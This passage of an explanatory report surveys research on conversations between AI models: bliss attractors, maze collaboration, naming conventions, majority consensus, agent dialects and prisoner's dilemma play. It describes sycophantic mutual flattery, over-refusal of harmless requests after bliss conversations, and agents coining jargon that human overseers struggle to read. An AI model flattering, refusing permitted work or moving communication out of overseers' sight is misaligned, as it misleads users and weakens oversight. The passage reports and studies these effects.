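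Chatbots reused their partner's constructions more often than chance would explain. For a construction of average frequency, the odds of finding it in what the partner said in the first half of the conversation were about 22% higher than the odds of finding it in an unrelated conversation. The same analysis of 650 telephone calls between people gave about 26%. The analysis counted only the partner's constructions, so a model that imitated itself couldn't have produced this result.

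In a further 506 conversations between two of the copies, Kandra and colleagues found that the copies' grammar grew more alike from start to finish, and fastest at the beginning. This could also have happened because both copies were losing their assigned ways of speaking and returning to GPT-4o's usual one.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared models with people more directly by having sixteen Gemma and Llama models write one speaker's lines, from the sixth turn on, in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. The models often matched the other speaker more closely than the original speaker had. In 62.5% of comparisons they came significantly closer to the length of the previous message, and in 79.2% they reused significantly more of its words.

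Base models generally copied more than their post-trained versions, although the post-trained models repeated more names. This helps explain agreeable drift, because it means much of the copying comes from text prediction rather than from training to please people.

### The "spiritual bliss" attractor

The best-known attractor appears in conversations without a task. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model. The company had analysed 200 open-ended, 30-turn conversations between two copies of the model.

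In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Many late messages contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji or only a description of silence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times in an average conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training. Some later accounts, including Ko and Geiping's, apply the 90% figure to the whole progression, but in the system card it refers only to the philosophical talk at the start.

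The state also appeared in conversations with a task. Claude Opus 4 entered it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even when it had a harmful role. One of these conversations began with plans for hidden servers and laundered cryptocurrency and ended with lines resembling Zen verse.

An attractor can change from one version of a chatbot to the next, and later Claude models mostly settled into states other than bliss. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports on 200 conversations for each of seven Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 reached bliss in 32% of its conversations, while the two 4.6 models tended to end by exchanging emoji. About 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. The most common subject also changed, from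 consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 to uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview.

Other companies' models can reach the same state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models hold five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. The prompt described both speakers as AI agents and let them discuss anything, and the first message was "Hello!". Another model classified each transcript into one of six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss.

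Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B generally reached bliss in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly didn't reach it. In one example, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth together and ended by offering to format it as a PDF. Two copies of Grok 4.3 came to focus on the court schedule of an imaginary lawsuit about a flood.

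Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested whether these conversations affected how the models answered later requests. They placed a finished conversation in a model's context and sent the model 300 harmful requests about science and medicine. The two Claude models already gave safe answers nearly every time. The other five gave safe answers more often after a conversation than without one. The gain was large for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modest for Grok and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano.

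A model can also appear safer by refusing more requests of every kind, so the researchers tested the models on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of these after a conversation than before. Grok refused about six times as many, so at least part of its gain in safety probably came from general caution.

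Safe answers rose more after conversations that reached bliss, but this doesn't show that bliss was the cause. The conversations that reached it came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others mostly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so any other difference between these two groups of models could explain the gap. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their checks suggests that bliss isn't necessary for safe answers to rise. When three DeepSeek conversations opened with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!", none reached bliss, but DeepSeek complied with fewer harmful requests afterwards.

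### Why conversations become agreeable

#### Training to please

Post-training encourages flattery and easy agreement, usually called sycophancy. A person talking to a sycophantic chatbot can keep disagreeing, but two such chatbots give way to each other. This fits the debates, in which agreement rose for all six models in the table, and probably also explains the compliments between Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini.

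Sycophancy doesn't explain everything that happened, however. Claude Haiku, Grok and Nemotron came to agree more even as they flattered less. A wish to please also doesn't determine the subject, since two chatbots could please each other while discussing a flood lawsuit as easily as cosmic unity.

#### Small biases and echo

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss state to what happens when an image generator repeatedly copies its own output until a slight bias becomes a caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary, each chatbot returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies.

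In the simplest version, each message multiplies the warmth of the previous one by a constant g. If the first message has warmth x₀, then after t further messages the warmth is

x_t = gᵗ x₀

If each message multiplies warmth by g = 1.1, warmth is 17 times its starting value after 30 messages, while with g = 0.9 only 4% of it is left. A bias too small to notice in a single reply can therefore dominate a long conversation, although real warmth can't grow without limit as it does in this formula.

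In the debates, flattery and comments on the conversation did pass between partners, which is one step this explanation requires. But not every tendency grew. Neutral discussants didn't become more extreme in their opinions, and Claude Haiku's flattery fell by half. Echo could make a tendency grow, but to predict which ones will and where long conversations end, a researcher would have to measure g for each trait in short exchanges.

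#### No way to stop

The way researchers connect chatbots may contribute to where these conversations end up, because the program asks for another reply even after both chatbots have said goodbye. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, proposes that the conversation reaches a natural stopping point, then turns to gratitude and then to bliss. Anthropic's data fits this well. When copies of Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

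Debates that the chatbots have no way to end follow a similar pattern. By the last three turns, about half of GPT-4o mini's conversational moves were social filler with no argument in it, up from under 2% at the start. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that such filler might also turn mystical because conversations drift towards statements that neither side can contradict, such as "All becomes One".

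Being unable to end the conversation is probably a major cause of the strangest endings. It is probably only a minor cause of agreement in general, since the copies that could stop were already warm and grateful within seven turns.

#### Shared training text

Companies train their models on much of the same writing, including spiritual literature and fiction about machines that become conscious. Two models could therefore converge because they have similar associations, even if neither influences the other. This would fit the fact that bliss appeared in models from four companies. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) also fits this explanation. It prompted single models to attend to their own processing, and models from different families described the resulting state in more similar terms than they used in any control condition.

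But different models mostly end up in different places, and shared text should lead them to the same one. Each model in the debates had its own characteristic ending, and contraction was far from complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't, although one company made both. Shared text may supply the spiritual vocabulary, while each model's own training affects whether it reaches bliss. Even the similarities may have another source, because models from different companies have similar post-training and some learned from the outputs of other models.

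#### Drift from the assistant persona

The helpful-assistant character a model learns in post-training can fade during a long conversation. Ko and Geiping cite two studies of this persona drift. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. Lu and colleagues (2026) identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity along which it moves away from the assistant character. Models drifted most in conversations with vulnerable users and in conversations where they reflected on themselves.

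Two copies of Claude discussing their own consciousness are having the kind of conversation that can cause persona drift, so drift explains bliss better than sycophancy does. GPT-4.1 nano provides suggestive evidence for this, because its copies were still offering each other practical help at the end and hadn't reached bliss.

Drift explains agreement less well, because GPT-4o mini's endless thanks exaggerate the assistant's manner rather than depart from it. Drift also doesn't easily explain the safety results. If refusing harmful requests is part of the assistant character, a model that has drifted far from that character should refuse fewer of them, but Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek refused more after reaching bliss. Either the models had drifted less than their writing suggests, or a model can lose the assistant's manner without losing its caution.

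#### Awareness of the partner

A chatbot might also behave differently because it can tell what kind of partner it has. According to Ko and Geiping, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that models can infer a conversation partner's characteristics from its reasoning, style and values, and adapt to them. A chatbot that identifies its partner as another AI has an obvious subject to discuss with it. Claude Opus 4's conversations often began with both copies remarking on how interesting it was to meet another AI.

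Knowing that the partner is an AI isn't enough to produce bliss. DeepSeek's arithmetic conversations didn't reach that state, even though their prompt, the same one used in its other conversations, identified the partner as an AI. Chatbots also seem able to reach agreement without being told this, since the prompt in the debates mentioned only an online forum and "the other individual". The debaters may soon have realized it, though, because Claude Haiku referred to itself as an AI during the debates, and its partners then began to describe themselves that way too.

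## Solving a shared task without an agreed protocol

Davidson and colleagues, of Microsoft Research and the Swiss university EPFL, used mazes to measure how well models work together when they have the same goal and can talk freely. A program can check whether a step that two models agree on runs into a wall, whereas it can't check whether they are right to agree that all is one.

Most of the mazes were 6-by-6 grids with walls in about 30% of the cells and a solution of seven to nine steps. The two models' half-hidden maps together showed the whole maze. Each pair had up to 50 turns to agree on a route, one step at a time.

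GPT-4.1 then read the transcript and extracted the route. A program checked this route under many coordinate systems, so that a pair wouldn't lose points for its choice of notation. The main score was

score = (a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the pair stops 2 steps short, it scores 0.75. A pair that ends up further from the goal than it started has a negative score.

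### A coordinate mix-up

One of the failures involved two copies of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. They started at (1,1) and had to reach (5,5). Their maps differed on the two cells next to the start:

| Cell | First agent's map | Second agent's map |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | Open | Hidden |
| Row 2, column 1 | Hidden | Wall |

1. The first agent put the row first in its coordinates but didn't say so. It reported that (1,2) and (2,1) were both open, although its map showed only that (1,2) was.
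2. The second agent put the column first. It therefore took (1,2) to mean column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall. It took (2,1) to mean column 2, row 1, which was hidden on its map.
3. The start and the goal gave no sign of the mismatch, because (1,1) and (5,5) mean the same cells in either order.

The second agent now has reason to reject the correct move, (1,2), and to accept (2,1). Suppose it proposes (2,1). The first agent agrees because it has just described (2,1) as open, but the two agents mean different cells by (2,1), and the one the second agent means is a wall.

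Grounding is researchers' term for the effort to make sure that both speakers mean the same thing by the same words. Copying a partner's notation doesn't achieve this. Both copies of Grok 3 were already writing two numbers in brackets, but they still needed to specify which number came first.

### Alone and in pairs

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models under three conditions: alone with the complete map, alone with both half-maps, and together with a copy of themselves. Half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two half-maps. When paired with a copy, virtually every model did worse than alone. The paired results varied widely:

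| Model | Average score with a copy | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, but two copies of it almost never reached the goal together. Claude Sonnet 4's result is partly an artefact of the grading. Its two copies sometimes split up to explore separately, and the grading software counted this as a failure even though the rules didn't clearly forbid it.

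The comparison is somewhat unfair to pairs. A model working alone proposed a complete route and could then review and correct it, while a pair could not take back a step once both had agreed to it. Part of the drop may come from playing step by step rather than from having a partner. Conversation length is a less likely cause, since conversations typically took 20 to 40 short messages and few failures came from running out of turns.

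Performance suffered most among small distilled models, which companies had trained on the outputs of another model. GPT-5 nano scored 0.38 with a copy of itself, far below GPT-5. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Grok 3 mini, which was reportedly not distilled, did much better than the larger Grok 3.

GPT-5 had almost no collaboration gap. Davidson and colleagues attribute its few failures to their software, which didn't recognise coordinates such as "r1c2". On 8-by-8 and 10-by-10 mazes, GPT-5 performed almost as well in pairs as alone, while the scores of the other strong models tested fell considerably. So connecting two chatbots doesn't inevitably create a gap. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and mazes of this size probably no longer challenge the best models. Which model opens the conversation can still matter when a strong model has a weak partner. GPT-5 and GPT-5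 nano scored 0.82 together when GPT-5 went first and 0.73 when GPT-5 nano did.

### What a good opening contains

The first messages of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini suggest why their paired results differ so much. o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, gave its partial map with numbered rows and columns. It stated where it was, asked for the missing cells and proposed a first step. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the symbols on its map meant but didn't propose a coordinate system or clearly define its starting position. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps at all. They asked about one cell at a time and often gave moves as "up" or "down", which made it harder to keep track of their position.

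To test whether such habits matter in general, Davidson and colleagues had language models label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. Each agent earned one point for settling the start and goal with its partner, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points if it reconciled its maps at the outset, or one if it did so gradually. The grounding score is the total divided by 8, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For example, a pair scores 6/8 = 0.75 if both agents settle the start and goal and share their maps, but only one tries to merge them and the pair reconciles them gradually.

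Pairings with higher grounding scores did better in the maze (correlation 0.69). Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead also did better, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.47 for the others. But the benefit of planning depended on grounding. In a statistical model that controlled for the strength of the agents and the difficulty of the maze, planning ahead made no significant difference when the grounding score was 0, and added about 0.24 when it was 1. This makes sense because an agent that has seen only half the map can't plan a whole route without guessing.

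These are correlations, and a capable model may be good at both grounding its language and reading mazes. Davidson and colleagues came closer to showing cause and effect by changing who wrote the opening. They let o3 begin a conversation with a weaker model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have supplied the full solution, but it did supply a coordinate system and a first step that the weaker models were able to follow.

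Bringing o3 in later helped less, and the benefit shrank as the two weak models' conversation grew longer, probably because o3 also imitates its partner. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly adopted its format. It still proposed coordinates, but planned only the next few steps instead of trying to establish the whole map. Quick adaptation therefore helps a pair only if the opening is worth imitating. The two models scored 0.77 and solved 52% of the mazes when o3 opened, but scored 0.62 and solved 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did.

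### Partners from different companies

Davidson and colleagues also paired everyday models from four companies. In this table of average scores, the model on the left opened the conversation:

| Opens | With Grok 3 mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
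| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Having different makers did not hinder these four models much. Most mixed pairs scored between the scores each model got when paired with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with every other model than with its own copy.

Scores depended more on which model opened the conversation than on which model spoke second. Models' average scores with their three partners from other companies ranged from 0.63 for GPT-4.1 to 0.87 for Grok 3 mini when they opened, but only from 0.68 to 0.79 when they spoke second. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average of the four as second speaker but only the third highest as opener.

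Two weak models could do worse together than either did with a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with a copy and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39, but together they scored 0.32 or 0.28, depending on which one went first.

Agreeable partners weren't always the best ones. In one transcript, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and "corrected" GPT-4.1, which accepted the error. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected to a step that Grok 3 mini had proposed, but withdrew the objection after Grok 3 mini reviewed what each had reported about the map. Partners disagreed in some way in about half the labelled conversations. The odds of disagreement were 40% lower between identical models, but the table shows that identical models weren't better teams.

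### How a group settles on a name

In the maze, the opener's coordinate system often became the pair's convention. A larger group with no opener and no leader can also arrive at a convention, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed with a naming game. Their standard group consisted of 24 copies of the same model, and the game went as follows:

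1. The software picks two agents at random and shows each the same ten letters, in a different random order.
2. It also shows each agent a record of that agent's last five games: both players' letters, whether they matched, and the points.
3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The software adds the game to both records and picks two agents again.

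The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points given its partner's behaviour. It didn't mention a wider group, so no agent had any reason to aim for general agreement.

At first the agents rarely matched, because they had no record of earlier games to go on. But they nearly always kept a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. In tests with only two letters, Llama 3.1 70B kept its letter after 99.4% of successes and switched after 97.3% of failures. A letter that happened to succeed early therefore appeared in more games and succeeded more often. For a while several letters were about equally popular, then one quickly took over. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all agreed on a letter by the 15th population round, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in about as many rounds, though each round includes more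 games in a larger group.

The winning letter wasn't random. When all 26 letters were available, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it. Groups also favoured some letters that individual agents didn't. With the letters Q and M, for example, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which is consistent with having no preference. The bias appeared in the third game, among agents that had failed twice:

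- An agent that had played Q and then M chose M in 55% of cases.
- An agent that had played M and then Q should have chosen Q in 55% of cases, if the two letters were interchangeable. It chose Q in only 15%.

The probability of choosing M in the third game was 56.3%, averaged over the eight equally likely histories of two games. Agents then encountered M and succeeded with it more often, which strengthened the bias. Testing one agent at the start would not have revealed this bias.

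Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other one. Below a certain threshold these agents changed little, but above it the whole group adopted their letter. The threshold depended on the model and on how strongly the group favoured its existing letter. The lowest was 2%, a single agent in a group of 48 copies of Llama 3, and the highest was 67%, with Llama 2. In comparable experiments with people, it was about 25%. Some groups of Llama 3.1 gave up the less favoured letter without outside pressure.

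Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how easily models from different companies would agree on a letter. The agents also earned points for every match, so they were learning to match their partners without exchanging ideas.

### Agreement without a reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the reward in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026. They gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. The software then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier choices and were not prompted to agree.

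Even so, most of the ten models tended to follow the majority. Let m be the difference between the numbers of agents holding the first and second opinions, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β is the "majority force", a number that depends on the model and the size of the group. Suppose 60 out of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2.

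- If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses the first opinion with a probability of 55%. This is less than the current 60%, so the majority tends to shrink.
- If β is 3, the probability is 77%, and the majority tends to grow.

A majority lasts only if β is above 1. For a group to reach complete agreement in a reasonable time, β must be above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

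For most models the majority force β falls as the group grows, which limits how large a group can agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The timing result for 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo rests on a single run. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to how well agents perceive the majority. An inability to count is unlikely to be the reason, because De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models or list lengths on counting tasks.

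Agreeing in large groups falls far short of teamwork. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that the agents saw only a list of choices, and that the findings don't show that the agents understood or learned from one another. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

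The agents could also see everyone's opinion, which made agreement easier. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents running on Mistral Large had to agree on a colour but could message only their neighbours in a network. They never reached a consensus, although most ended up among neighbours who shared their colour.

A group can also agree on a wrong answer. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that larger groups settle more predictably on one of two words, and that this word can differ from the one an individual model prefers. For instance, a single Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". This doesn't harm the task when the words are arbitrary. But *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated groups of up to 10,000 agents that exchanged opinions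 on factual claims, and the groups confidently adopted false claims for four of the eight models tested.

### Reports of private languages

A convention that works for two chatbots may be hard for people to read, and news stories have repeatedly called such conventions secret languages. The best-known cases had quite different causes.

In 2017, Facebook researchers built two small negotiating programs that had to divide books, hats and balls between them. The programs first learned from human negotiations, then negotiated with each other while the training software adjusted their weights to get better deals. Because the training rewarded good deals but not readable English, their messages degenerated into repetitive strings of ordinary words. The researchers changed the training because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people. News stories wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut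 the programs down in alarm. Davidson and colleagues note that codes agents develop through this kind of training are often unreadable to people. Unlike in-context adaptation, this learning was stored in the programs' weights and lasted beyond a single conversation.

A widely shared video from February 2025, called GibberLink, shows two voice assistants discussing a hotel booking. Once each has identified the other as an AI, they switch from speech to rapid beeps. The developers had programmed this switch and supplied existing software that converts text into sound, so the assistants did not invent a protocol of their own. The beeps carried ordinary English sentences, which anyone with the same software could turn back into text.

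The 2026 simulations by Emergence, a New York start-up, are closer to a real case. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the company's full report, describes eight virtual worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds used models from one developer and the eighth used a mixture. For 16 days in most of the worlds, the agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted. Nobody told them to invent a language, but some coined expressions that others took up. One Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" was the agents' term for independent reviewers, so the sentence probably meant that the paper had become more accurate after three reviews.

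Published figures differ on how much of this people could understand. According to The Insider, 40% of messages were unintelligible in the Gemini world, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. 24tv.ua's *Чат-боты придумали свой собственный язык и скрывают свои разговоры от наблюдателей*, which relies on Euronews, gives 55%, 50% and over 40% for the same three worlds, and about 20% for DeepSeek. It also reports that the Qwen and Mistral agents remained understandable. The summary of Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) describes up to half the messages as unintelligible.

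Both sets of figures come from other language models, which were instructed to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. The figures therefore don't count messages that people failed to understand, and messages between human specialists might also fail that test. There was only one world per developer, so the differences between companies could be due to chance.

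Emergence's report, as The Insider notes, cautions that shared jargon isn't evidence of deliberate concealment, although the 24tv.ua headline claims that the chatbots are hiding their conversations. The Mistral agents repeated the phrase "ledger remembers who" nearly 5,000 times, and their world was among the most readable. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) adds that agents used less jargon when different models took part. This may be because dialects grow partly from the habits that copies of one model share, but the finding comes from only one mixed world.

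ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí* quotes a linguist's suggestion that the agents were saving computing power by communicating more efficiently. This may explain some abbreviations, but not the sentence about cold hands, which is longer than the plain version, "Three independent reviews made the paper more accurate." Attractors like those that led other chatbots from ordinary topics to Zen-like verse are at least as plausible an explanation for the poetic style. The agents also had long-term memory, so their expressions could outlast a single conversation.

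Saving words does seem to matter when the limit is strict. *GlossoGen* (2026) gave agents a joint emergency-response task in which each had only part of the information and could send only a limited amount of text. When the agents also had a stage for reviewing what had gone wrong, sufficiently capable models developed codes that were no longer English and had grammatical rules for forming new expressions. Agents that joined later could learn these codes, and so could some models that were too weak to invent one. Those weaker models learned rules that other agents had made up, which is better evidence of learning than a shared notation in a maze, where both partners knew the possible coordinate systems before they met.

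## Cooperation when interests conflict

In the maze and the naming game, anything that helped one model also helped its partner. To test whether a model will give up a gain for mutual benefit, researchers need a game in which one player can benefit at the other's expense. They most often use the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950.

### The prisoner's dilemma

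Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The usual points are:

| First player | Second player | Points for the first | Points for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

A player always gets more by defecting, earning 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have had if both had cooperated.

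If the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Over ten rounds, the totals work out as follows:

- Two players who always cooperate get 10 × 3 = 30 points each.
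- If one of them defects only in round 10, that player gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 and the other gets 27.
- A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in round 1 and 1 point in each later round, which makes 14. Tit-for-tat gets 0 + 9 = 9.

Constant defection beats tit-for-tat by 14 points to 9, but scores less than half of what constant cooperation would have scored. Defecting in round 10 raises a player's score because the partner has no later round to retaliate in.

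Backward induction extends this reasoning to the whole game. If both players will defect in round 10 whatever happens, nothing they do in round 9 can change that, so they should defect in round 9 too. The same argument then applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Two players who follow it get 10 points each instead of 30.

The argument requires a known last round. If the game instead ends after each round with probability p, it lasts 1/p rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation then earns 3/p points on average, and constant defection earns 5 + (1 − p)/p. Cooperation does better whenever p is below 50%. If p is 10%, for example, cooperation earns 30 points and defection earns 14, while if p is 75%, cooperation earns 4 and defection earns 5.3.

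### Cooperation rates across models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models made 826,990 decisions over 51,906 trials. Before each move, a model read the rules, the number of rounds and both players' previous moves. The options had neutral names such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" couldn't influence the choice.

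Only 16 of the models, mostly cheap ones, played each other. They also played copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of opponent and game. The nine frontier models, which are more capable and expensive, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per combination.

Averaged over ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The games included contributing to a common fund and harvesting a shared resource. According to a review that Affonso cites, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

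The models had similar skill at competing but differed widely in how much they cooperated. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was about 0.5 for the 25 cooperation rates, compared with 0.11 for strategic reasoning and 0.06 for success in coordination games. Competitiveness scores also differed little, from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso describes the range of cooperation rates as a 48-fold divergence, but the coefficient of variation is a better measure because a ratio is misleading when the smaller number is close to zero.

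Some of this spread comes from the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model that also played other chatbots. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did and responded to it the way it actually did, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, still below Opus's 68%. This is a rough estimate, because a partner's moves depend partly on the model's own. But opponents can't explain GPT-5 nano's result, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when its partner had just cooperated.

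Cooperation also changed greatly between versions from the same company:

| Model line | Cooperation rate, oldest version first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 mini 38.5%, GPT-5 mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 nano 15.1%, GPT-5 nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
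| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

Among the cheap models, cooperation declined at OpenAI and rose at Google, which is the trend Affonso emphasises. But OpenAI's larger models became less cooperative and then recovered, and cooperation in Google's Pro line fell back. Upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would raise defection from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. Affonso mistakenly warns that the newer model would defect 33 times more often. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 nano.

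Anthropic's four frontier models were much closer together, cooperating 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, but its two Haiku variants cooperated only about 39% of the time. Testing a model is therefore a much better way to learn how often it cooperates than knowing which company made it.

### The last round

An average can hide when a model cooperates and with whom. This table breaks the rates down for seven models, with all figures in per cent:

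| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
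| GPT-5 nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated about half the time in round 9 and almost never in round 10, so they evidently took into account that the game was ending. They stopped short of full backward induction, which would have meant defecting from round 1, and they earned more against tit-for-tat as a result. GPT-5 nano nearly always defected, whatever its partner did. One model outside the table, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a partner could have got more cooperation from it by defecting.

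Claude Opus 4.6's behavior is the hardest to interpret. The model cooperated in 57% of last rounds, while people typically cooperate in only 10–20%. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation a settled value for it, and notes that fairness and mutual benefit appear in the written reasoning of such models even in round 10. But Affonso can't rule out that these models simply don't apply backward induction to cooperation.

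A failure to reason backwards seems the less likely explanation. Defecting in round 10 only requires recognising that no round follows, and Anthropic's models did about as well as others in strategic games. The sample prompt that Affonso shows also doesn't tell the model to maximise its own points. If its partner cooperates, the pair gets 6 points in total when the model cooperates and 5 when it defects, so cooperating isn't a mistake for a model that takes both players' points into account.

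Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a defection, though, which is close to tit-for-tat, so if it does have a settled value, that value isn't unconditional kindness. Its cooperation rate also hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10, as you would expect if it copied its partner's last move without considering which round it was in. Such copying would be a habit rather than a value or a failed calculation.

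An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model to maximise its own points and asking which move in round 10 would achieve that. If the model correctly named defection but cooperated anyway, a miscalculation wouldn't explain its choice. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but didn't do so at scale.

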